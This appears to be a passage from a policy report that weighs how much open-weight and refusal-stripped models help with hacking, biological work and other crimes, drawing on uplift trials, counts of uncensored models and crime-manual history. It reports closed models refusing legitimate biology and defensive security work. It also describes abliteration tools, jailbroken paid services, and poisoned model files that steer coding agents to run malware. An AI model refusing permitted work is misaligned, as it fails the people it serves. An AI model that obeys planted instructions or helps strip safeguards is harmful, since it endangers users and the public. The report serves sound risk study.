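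The attack on the simulated network had 32 steps, and no defenders tried to stop it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. In the exploit test that UK AISI and CAISI ran, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best closed models.

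GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview on some exploit tasks about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That lag is within AISI's range, even though Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. AISI had warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would match that advance, but Anthropic's study suggests that GLM-5.3 has largely done so.

Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that an attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make many attempts with a weaker model for the price of one with a stronger model, but this helps only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds.

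A gap in hacking ability, measured in months, is a poor guide to how much a model can help with other crimes. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, shown below as percentages, vary widely by type of task.

| Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
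| Building exploits | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The open model was far behind on long practical tasks with computers but almost level on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. The gap on the science questions was small partly because all three models scored close to the maximum. Still, explaining a chemical process is closer to answering those questions than to completing long computer tasks, so somebody who wants such an explanation doesn't need to wait for open models to catch up with the best closed ones.

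Comparisons in biology are also difficult because closed models often refuse the test. In July 2026, *Five Things*, from the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), described an experiment in which the research organisation RAND gave AI agents a series of biology tasks. The open-weight models, which included DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM-5.1, did surprisingly well. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so their scores are a poor measure of what they could have done. Grok did worst, largely because it misunderstood which computer hardware it could use, a trivial error that a human user would easily have cleared up. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what open models can do than of how far they are behind closed ones.

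AISI regards the gap of four to seven months between closed and open models in hacking as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with open models. The time is short, but software companies can use it. Defenders have no comparable opportunity with explosives, because the chemistry cannot be patched and much of it was known long before language models existed.

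## Trials of whether novices do better with a model

An expert who grades a model's answer can judge whether it is correct, but not whether a beginner could follow it. A first-time baker with a complete bread recipe still won't know how the dough should feel when it is ready. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for skills like this, which people have but find hard to put into words. People mostly gain it through practice or by watching someone else. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a biosafety officer describes picking it up over nearly three decades.

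Someone with instructions for a crime may therefore still lack the tacit knowledge to carry them out, at least where the crime involves physical work. Specialists disagree about how much protection this gives. Revill and Jefferson, writing about bioterrorism, argue that information technology has already eroded part of that protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on it, because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills.

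Researchers can test whether a model helps novices by giving some of them a model and others only the internet, then comparing what they achieve. If they assign the model at random, the two groups should be similar in other respects, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the model.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

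The tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus that does not cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts. They received goals but no instructions, had to work out which of the available materials they needed, and could not ask another person for help. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

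People in the first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial is therefore more relevant to unlocked models than a test of the companies' ordinary services would be, although switching off the classifiers does not remove a model's trained tendency to refuse.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without.

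Nine successes are far too few to show which group was really better. One more success would have brought the model group to 6.5%, level with the other, and a second would have put it ahead at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, of 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models could have cut a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them.

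The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other people had also expected more successes. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

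| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. That would fit the idea of tacit knowledge, but there were only 17 virologists and their predictions varied a lot.

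### Signs of faster progress

Counting only the people who finished everything leaves out those who got most of the way, so Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which also included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. They estimated that models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That would raise a 10% chance of success to 14%. They estimated a probability of about 85% that models help at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

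The clearest gain was in growing cells. About 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of people without, and the model group did so six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, all except the last stage of assembling DNA. Models evidently helped novices start and keep going, but many still got stuck before the end. Some of them might have finished if they had had more than eight weeks.

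Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which is close to learning by watching someone.

### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

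*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, gives reasons to doubt that the result proves tacit knowledge protects against misuse, which is how many readers took it. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, read the participants' conversations with the models and compared them with the laboratory notebooks.

They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and the right method before doing any manual work. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the practical work seemed to be the difficult part.

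But many of the 56 had asked for several sets of materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of them also used the right method. The success rate in the practical work could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The higher figure probably overstates the novices' manual skill, because people who make good decisions on paper may also be more careful at the bench. Even so, it leaves less for tacit knowledge to explain. The models had often given wrong advice, and novices could not tell that it was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

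After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. That forecast may be too low if wrong advice was a major reason people failed.

### Biology on a screen

A second study published in February 2026 had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems that they could solve entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, using models for some sets and only the internet for others. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models.

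Accuracy rose from about 5% for novices without models to just over 17% for novices with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The gain is large, although people with models got most of these questions wrong.

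On a test of practical problems in virology, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. Expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no models. The study shows that novices with models can outscore experts under these conditions, but not that they have the experts' expertise.

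The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Some participants evidently rejected good answers or asked poor questions. As models improve, novices may get better results by trusting them, though in a laboratory they would have no way of knowing which answers to trust.

The study is also widely cited for its finding on safeguards. In the summary, Zhang and colleagues state that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The measurement supports a weaker claim, that an automated search of participants' written responses found no sign that 89.6% of them had struggled with safeguards. That figure would include anyone who met a refusal, reworded the question and carried on without mentioning it.

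The questions also came from scientific tests and stated no criminal purpose, so they gave models less reason to refuse than a request for a weapon would. If the figure is roughly right, an unlocked model would have given these novices little extra help, because the ordinary models were already answering the questions.

### How both results can hold

Novices in the computer study could paste a complete, expertly worded question into a model. Novices in the laboratory had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it accurately and work out what to ask. A model that can answer an expert's question may be of little use to someone who doesn't know how to ask it.

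People in the laboratory also learned from their failures, which people can't do during a test. When an attempt went wrong, they could look for the reason online and try again for up to eight weeks. This gave the group without models time to make up for some of what it lacked.

A large gain in knowledge can also go undetected in a small trial if few people have the manual skill to use it. Suppose 30% of novices can work out a sound plan from the internet and 60% can with a model, but only one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. The success rates would be 3% and 6%. In groups the size of Active Site's, about two people would succeed without the model and five with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

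One long virology task in the computer study bears directly on the comparison with existing manuals, because the organisers gave both groups the published paper that described the method. People without models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, which is no real difference. This is not strong evidence, because the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it suggests that much of a model's value lies in finding and assembling information, and that a person who already has a good document gains less.

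### Plans that nobody carries out

Before these trials, researchers mostly tested whether models helped people write plans. In a 2024 study by RAND, 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a model and some with only the internet. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 50 biologists and 50 students and found only small gains that could have been due to chance. Both studies tested models that are now outdated, and RAND's were from the summer of 2023.

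*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much larger planning study. Amazon had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, using an unreleased model or a search engine. Some wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

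The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was unlikely to be due to chance and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale. They found material improvement only in the radiological scenario. Yet experts judged the instruction in 69% of the chemical plans written with the model to be at least as good as an experienced teacher's. A model can evidently give expert answers without helping a novice more than a search engine would, so grading its answers cannot replace a trial.

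Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. Amazon also tested its own product, and it had little to gain from reporting a problem with it.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model further and updating its content filters, and the model then passed a repeat of the test. Users of an open-weight model could undo both measures, so for such a model the result from before the fix would be more informative.

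### Hacking and the age of the evidence

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of hacking skill run for the UK's AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers asked 157 people of varying skill to carry out three simulated attacks, each with several stages, and let half the participants use models. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest one, models raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but most differences in the trial were not statistically significant.

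Novices gained most at the beginning of an attack, much as in the laboratory. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the novices with models met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more further messages to deal with it. An unlocked model would have spared them this delay but would not have made the harder attacks easier.

These results were out of date within a month of publication. RAND repeated the challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer by itself, using models available in April 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The person running Claude Code used no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when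 the program got stuck.

The simulated systems had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Even so, the change shows how novices can do without tacit knowledge when a model does the work itself instead of explaining it. The open-weight GLM-5.3 has since done at least as well in Anthropic's exploit-building tests as Opus 4.6, one of the Claude models in the experiment on simulated systems. A novice may therefore no longer need a closed model for such attacks.

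Physical work has not changed so abruptly, because people still have to do it by hand. But both February studies used models from 2025, and at least one open-weight model has since overtaken most of them in general ability. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors notes, in a piece for the evaluation group METR (2026), that developers released four leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year.

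The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. Developers could then tighten a model's safeguards if a trial revealed a problem after release. The author acknowledges that this does not work for releases that cannot be reversed. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore need the trial's results before release, and would also have to judge how much better novices might become at using the model later. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to models never showed them a photograph of their work.

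### Fraud, drugs and explosives

The laboratory result has almost no bearing on fraudulent letters, because writing one takes no manual skill. The computer study is more similar to letter writing, but its large gain does not apply either. That gain came from questions that hardly any novice could answer unaided, whereas many people can write a passable letter without help.

The laboratory trial is more relevant to drugs and explosives, because making them involves physical work. Its participants had advantages that a criminal lacks. Active Site supplied the materials and equipment, nobody had to hide, and participants lost only time when an attempt failed. But Active Site barred them from studying the tasks outside the sessions, while a criminal may have months to prepare and an accomplice to ask.

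Task difficulty also affected success in the trial much more than access to a model did. Without a model, 55% of people learned to grow cells, but fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks. Novices might therefore succeed at a simpler crime even though few succeed at producing a virus, and the gain from models in chemistry might differ from the modest gain in biology. To estimate the gain for explosives, researchers would first need to know how often novices succeed with an ordinary manual.

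Averages are also less informative about crimes in which a single success can kill many people. A trial with 77 people in each group can roughly estimate how much a typical novice gains, but it is too small to detect whether a model lets one person in a thousand succeed who would otherwise have failed. Such rare cases matter because an unlocked model in wide circulation could reach many thousands of people.

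## Unlocked models in circulation

Several groups tried to count unlocked models in 2025 and 2026, mostly on Hugging Face. Each model there is stored in a repository, a public folder that holds its files, a description and labels that the uploader chooses. Repositories are easy to count, but interpreting the total is harder.

### The survey of 8,608 repositories

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, labels or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories belonging to 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. These were a small share of the more than two million models on the site. One popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, alone had 38.4 million downloads.

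A few uploaders supplied most of what people downloaded. The largest account held 1,593 of the repositories, and the top 20 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads. Sokhansanj suggests that making a reliable unlocked model takes some expertise, so users go to uploaders with a good reputation. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which suits a good home graphics card.

Sokhansanj also put 50 requests to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied, fully or in part, with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified models. On requests for harmful instructions, such as a script for a phishing attack, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgement of compliance matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

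The compliance figures are therefore probably accurate, but the requests are an odd test of whether a model will help with crime. Sokhansanj based many of them on European and Chinese regulations, so a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty counts as an unsafe answer, as do instructions for making an illegal drug. The grading did not cover whether instructions would work. A script picked the 20 models by family and favoured large and recent ones, so they were not a random sample. Even these models did not comply with a fifth of the requests, so a model's label is weak evidence that it is fully unlocked.

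### Counts from 2026

ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) found 6,644 models in a July 2026 search of Hugging Face for five labels. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The figure of more than 6,500 that Stokel-Walker reported probably comes from this search. In May 2026, NPR reported over 6,000 abliterated models on the site, up from about 600 in 2024.

A Financial Times investigation of May 2026, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), includes a separate count from the creator of one popular removal tool. The creator said people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025 and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times, though the creator has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers.

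Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and which training material each had used. A program then used this information, rather than labels, to infer that 11,598 of the models lacked safeguards. The researchers tested 84 of these at random and all lacked safeguards, so the program was probably wrong about fewer than 4% of the models it picked out.

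| Count | Date | How the models were found | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Family links and training material | 11,598 | More than 1 million each for 25 models |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 18 search terms | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | One tool maker's own figures | Over 3,500 | 13 million since 2025 |
| ThreatDown | July 2026 | Five labels | 6,644 | 22 million in 30 days |

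The totals in the table do not establish a trend, because the fall from 8,608 to 6,644 is at least partly due to different search terms. Sokhansanj's included "roleplay" and ThreatDown's did not. ThreatDown's monthly figures are better evidence of growth because they use the same labels throughout. ThreatDown found 75 models first published in July 2025, 822 in April 2026 and 611 in June. About two-thirds of the 6,644 were less than a year old.

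### Labels, copies and automated downloads

Labels can be misleading. An uploader may call a model uncensored when it still refuses many requests, or give an unlocked model an innocent name. The label "roleplay" also includes models that people altered for interactive fiction and that may never have had their refusals removed.

Lin and colleagues avoid this problem but have another, because they count every model without adequate safeguards, including those released that way. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has more than 19 million downloads, but it is an ordinary base model that its developer published without safeguards. It had no refusals to remove, so it is not an unlocked model in the sense used here.

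Duplicates inflate the number of repositories. After someone unlocks a model, others often upload compressed versions for different computers, each in its own repository. In Sokhansanj's survey, 47.5% of repositories showed signs of compression but received only 10.1% of the downloads. The busiest uploaders seem to convert other people's models in bulk. The number of separately unlocked models must be well below 8,608, though nobody has worked out how far below. ThreatDown does not explain how it treated these copies.

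Download totals are even harder to interpret because Hugging Face does not publish how many different people are behind them. A program that starts on a newly rented computer every morning may download the same model 30 times a month. AI agents also add to the traffic. A summary of Hugging Face's own analysis by news.baeke.info (2026) describes coding agents that contact the site directly, and repeats the company's caution that its figures do not measure private use.

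Other gaps make the totals too low. Hugging Face gave no download figures for 837 of the repositories in Sokhansanj's survey. One download can also serve thousands of people if the person who downloaded the model runs it as a service or passes the file on. Lin and colleagues also found a third of their models on five other platforms, where Hugging Face does not count downloads.

### From removing refusals to renting a model

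Ready-made uncensored models have been on Hugging Face since at least 2023, according to *What does abliteration actually cost*, an article on the forum LessWrong. Making one at the time meant retraining a model on examples with the refusals removed. From 2024, abliteration reduced the resources needed, and tools for removing refusals later automated the process.

The Financial Times tried such a tool in May 2026 with the security company Alice. The tool removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes and, by the newspaper's account, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered a question the original had refused, about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories depicting child sexual abuse.

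These tests are good evidence that a newspaper can now do what once took a specialist, but weaker evidence of danger, because the article does not report whether the chemical answer was correct or the code worked. Toxicology references also generally list lethal doses.

The tool's creator told the newspaper that Gemma 4's safeguards were removed 90 minutes after Google released the model. In 2024, a good unlocked version of Llama 3 70B took 20 days to appear. The two models differ, and the newer figure is the creator's own, but either delay gives a developer little time to react. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration was a known challenge for all open models. GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the tool, said it bans material directly supporting unlawful attacks but allows code with educational value, even if someone could use it to develop malware.

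Most users have no need of the tool, because they can download a finished model or pay somebody to run one.

| Route | What the user needs | Who else could notice or intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals | The original weights, a tool, a suitable computer and some patience | Nobody, once the user has the weights and the tool |
| Downloading an unlocked model | A computer that can run it | The download site, until the user has the file |
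| Paying for a hosted model | A web browser and a means of payment | The seller, and the companies that supply its computers and handle its payments |

Anyone who downloads a model that has already been unlocked is trusting a stranger's file. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models that contained attacks on their users. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that two contained hidden software for taking over a Windows computer, while three were designed to make AI coding agents download and run a harmful program. Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Malspark's headline refers to more than 2,400 "victims", which would be accurate only if each download came from a different person and led to an infection. The attackers had added the trigger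 to the first two models only on 26 November, the day before Malspark published its findings.

Paid hosting makes even the largest unlocked models available to ordinary users, but it was still rare in October 2025. That month, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that gives developers access to models.

By September 2026 criminals could subscribe to an uncensored AI service advertised on a hacking forum. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos noticed the advertisement on 24 August. The service cost $35 to $75 a month according to the forum post and $22 to $47.14 on the seller's website. The seller claimed to have its own 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

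Sophos asked the cheapest version of the service for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and got source code with an explanation in Russian. The company did not run the code, so the test shows that the service complies with such a request, but not whether the code works. If Sophos is right that the service is built on Qwen, Alibaba cannot switch it off, whereas xAI can cut off those who resold jailbroken access to Grok.

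A start-up in Palo Alto, California, sells much the same thing openly. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that at the end of August 2026 the company launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the refusals removed. The company told Wright that its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. In October it added a cheaper version, based on a DeepSeek model, for "product owners and defenders". Wright also cites a TechCrunch report that the company's AI had agreed to write code for stealing passwords saved in a browser and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

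The company advertises that it does not store customers' requests or the model's answers. If this is true, investigators who identify a customer will not be able to get that customer's conversations from the company.

### What Hugging Face removes

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" makes this rule hard to apply to unlocked models, because a person who removes all of a model's refusals may not intend it to write malicious code, even though it will do so on request.

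In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had abliterated for offensive hacking, as the model's name indicated. The uploader's other models stayed up, including a second abliterated GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. The uploader also advertised an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model whose hacking knowledge Moonshot had tried to limit.

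Stokel-Walker found other models on Hugging Face in November that their makers openly promoted for offensive hacking. The makers of one, also based on GLM-5.3, claimed that it had produced working ransomware and software that records what people type. The presence of these models makes it hard to conclude that Hugging Face tolerates abliteration and objects only to the advertising. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

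Chance may be part of the explanation. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the site did not screen for uncensored models and stepped in only when users reported them. Whether a model stayed up would then depend on whether anyone reported it. If the site enforced its policy mainly by checking names and descriptions, uploaders could choose blander ones, and counts that rely on labels would fall even if just as many unlocked models remained.

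Removing a model from one site also leaves copies on other sites. Hugging Face had disabled all five booby-trapped models by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the same files still available from another host, with 173 downloads. An unlocked model that its users want to keep will surely remain available after a takedown, since even a file that attacks its users did.

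### Lawful reasons for wanting one

In July 2026, after AI agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* adds that this kept sensitive data about the attack inside the company.

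This story is a better argument for open weights than for unlocked models, although people often use it to defend the latter. The published version of GLM-5.2 already refused very little practical security work, as CAISI had found in its tests. Hugging Face needed a model that it could run privately and that would not refuse a defender's requests as if they came from an attacker. It is not clear that it needed one with every refusal removed.

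The Palo Alto company's co-founder argues more broadly that defenders have to imitate attackers to prepare for them, and that unlocked models let defenders move faster, according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report. Some customers only want a model that refuses fewer harmless requests. Wright notes that many Fable 5 users complained in June about such refusals on questions about biology and computer security.

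The creator of the removal tool told Stokel-Walker that unlocking does nothing more than turn a model into "an answering machine". According to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site that summarised Stokel-Walker's article, the creator also claims that most demand comes from legitimate research. No published figures support this, and the creator is hardly neutral. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, is more persuasive because he accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, even though he worries about free distribution. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks.

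Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no limits. A model that helped a security team analyse malware but still refused to help with a bombing would meet most of the lawful needs people cite. The usual way of unlocking a model, however, removes both kinds of refusal.

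### Use that nobody can see

Lin and colleagues looked for unlocked models in places where people advertise their uses. They found 52 web services and 229 programs on GitHub that used such models, along with 32 listings on three underground forums. Many of the services offered erotic role-play, some of it involving children, and others offered uncensored chat, hacking help or malicious code. NPR reports that several people on the social network X described using abliterated models to generate pornography.

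Sexual content may therefore be one of the main reasons people want these models, which would make download totals a poor guide to interest in weapons or fraud. But this evidence overrepresents businesses, which have to be visible to attract customers. Someone planning a crime alone has every reason to stay hidden, and private lawful users, such as a company's security team, are just as hard to find.

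Download figures would not reveal a rise in dangerous use either. Suppose 100,000 people accounted for the 22 million downloads in ThreatDown's count, and ten of them wanted help with a bombing. If those ten became 100, the total number of users would rise by less than a tenth of one percent, a change too small to notice among the repeated and automated downloads.

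## Crime manuals before AI and criminal cases involving AI

Instructions for committing crimes were in print long before language models existed. The best-known example is *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 book about making explosives, weapons and drugs, which came up in several American bombing cases in the 1980s and 1990s.

After the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, Congress asked for a study of how easily people could get bomb-making instructions and whether terrorists used them. The US Department of Justice (1997) published the results in its *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information*. Its staff found at least 50 publications on the subject in a cursory search of the Library of Congress, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Manuals for soldiers, farmers and road builders also contained useful information. Judging what an unlocked model adds requires comparing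 it with this material, most of which has been available for decades.

### Manuals in the hands of bombers

In two of the department's cases, it could show that offenders had bomb-making manuals, and it inferred that they had used them. Walter Leroy Moody killed a federal judge and a lawyer with bombs, and investigators found a copy of the *Cookbook* in his house. After the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, investigators found bomb-making manuals with people connected to the crime.

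The evidence is better for three people in Oklahoma who began building a bomb in November 1995. They planned to attack either a Jewish organisation or a civil rights group, but the FBI arrested them first. They had followed one manual for the main part of the bomb and tried to follow another for the detonator. Agents also found the *Cookbook* in the house. People would probably have blamed it if it had been the only book there, but the department identified the other two manuals as the source.

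A bombing suspect in Kansas admitted copying a device from a *Reader's Digest* article that described the bombs in the Moody case. The confession is stronger evidence that the suspect used the publication than ownership alone would be. The source was also a family magazine, an unlikely target for restriction.

The department called possession "strong circumstantial evidence" that a person had used the instructions. That is often a fair inference, but using the instructions doesn't show that the person needed them. People who already intend to build a bomb are more likely than others to buy books on the subject. Suppose police find manuals in the homes of 60 out of 100 bombers. If 30 of those 60 would have given up without a manual, the manuals caused 30 bombings. If all 60 could have learned the same things elsewhere, the manuals caused none, but police would still find 60 manuals.

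Bombings in the United States increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the FBI's survey did not examine whether published instructions contributed. The Justice Department acknowledged that it had no data on what share of the increase, if any, came from easier access to instructions. The FBI and the federal agency responsible for explosives still expected manuals to keep playing a significant role, based on their experience of individual cases.

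Some of those cases went badly for the manual's reader. In August 1996 two boys in Massachusetts, aged 11 and 14, severely burned themselves while following instructions from the internet. The department also knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device. Around half came with sketches or descriptions taken from public sources, including thrillers, which could make a threat look convincing. But as far as the department knew, nobody had used published information to build a working device.

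### The Hit Man murders

The evidence that *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* contributed to a particular crime is stronger than the evidence for the *Cookbook*. Paladin Press published *Hit Man* in 1983 and sold about 13,000 copies. In March 1993 James Perry, who had bought a copy, murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry, hoping to get the $2 million settlement Trevor had received for injuries.

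Investigators found the book in Perry's apartment. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), Judge Luttig compared Perry's conduct with the book's instructions on more than a dozen points, from how he found his client to how he disposed of the weapon. Some matches mean little, since killers who have never read a manual also attack people at home and try to make a murder look like a burglary. Others are so specific that it would be hard to explain them all as coincidence.

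Perry almost certainly used the book, but he might have killed without it. Lawrence Horn had a large financial motive and had already found a man willing to commit the murders. The manual probably affected how the murders were carried out more than whether they happened.

The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*, Paladin formally accepted that it had intended criminals to use the book and had known that they would. A district judge ruled that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, still blocked the suit because the book taught murder without inciting anyone to commit it. The appeals court reversed that decision 3–0, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Shield for Publisher of Murder Text* (1997).

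Paladin's insurer then settled the case, so no jury decided how much the book had contributed to the deaths. In 2001 the victims of an attempted contract killing brought a similar suit in Oregon. Paladin made no such concessions this time, but the court let the case proceed because it thought the publisher's intentions were clear from the book's content and marketing. That case also ended in a settlement.

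Paladin agreed to stop selling *Hit Man*, but used copies are still easy to find online. A developer who withdraws an open-weight model is in much the same position, except that people can copy a model's files without limit.

### What the law requires

American prosecutors could already use laws against conspiracy, solicitation, and aiding and abetting, but the Department of Justice found gaps in all of them. The general law on aiding and abetting, for instance, applies only if somebody commits the crime and the helper shared the criminal intent. The department also warned that the First Amendment usually protects people who publish truthful information they obtained lawfully, even when it is dangerous.

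Congress eventually passed a narrower law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes. The law makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends somebody to use it for a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to do so.

That wording would be hard to apply to most people who share unlocked models. Someone who uploads a model for everyone usually knows nothing about any particular recipient's plans, and may want to help security researchers. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model counts as information about explosives. The Oregon ruling suggests, though only by analogy, that an uploader who advertised a model for committing crimes would be in a weaker legal position than one who did not.

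### Counting cases that involve AI

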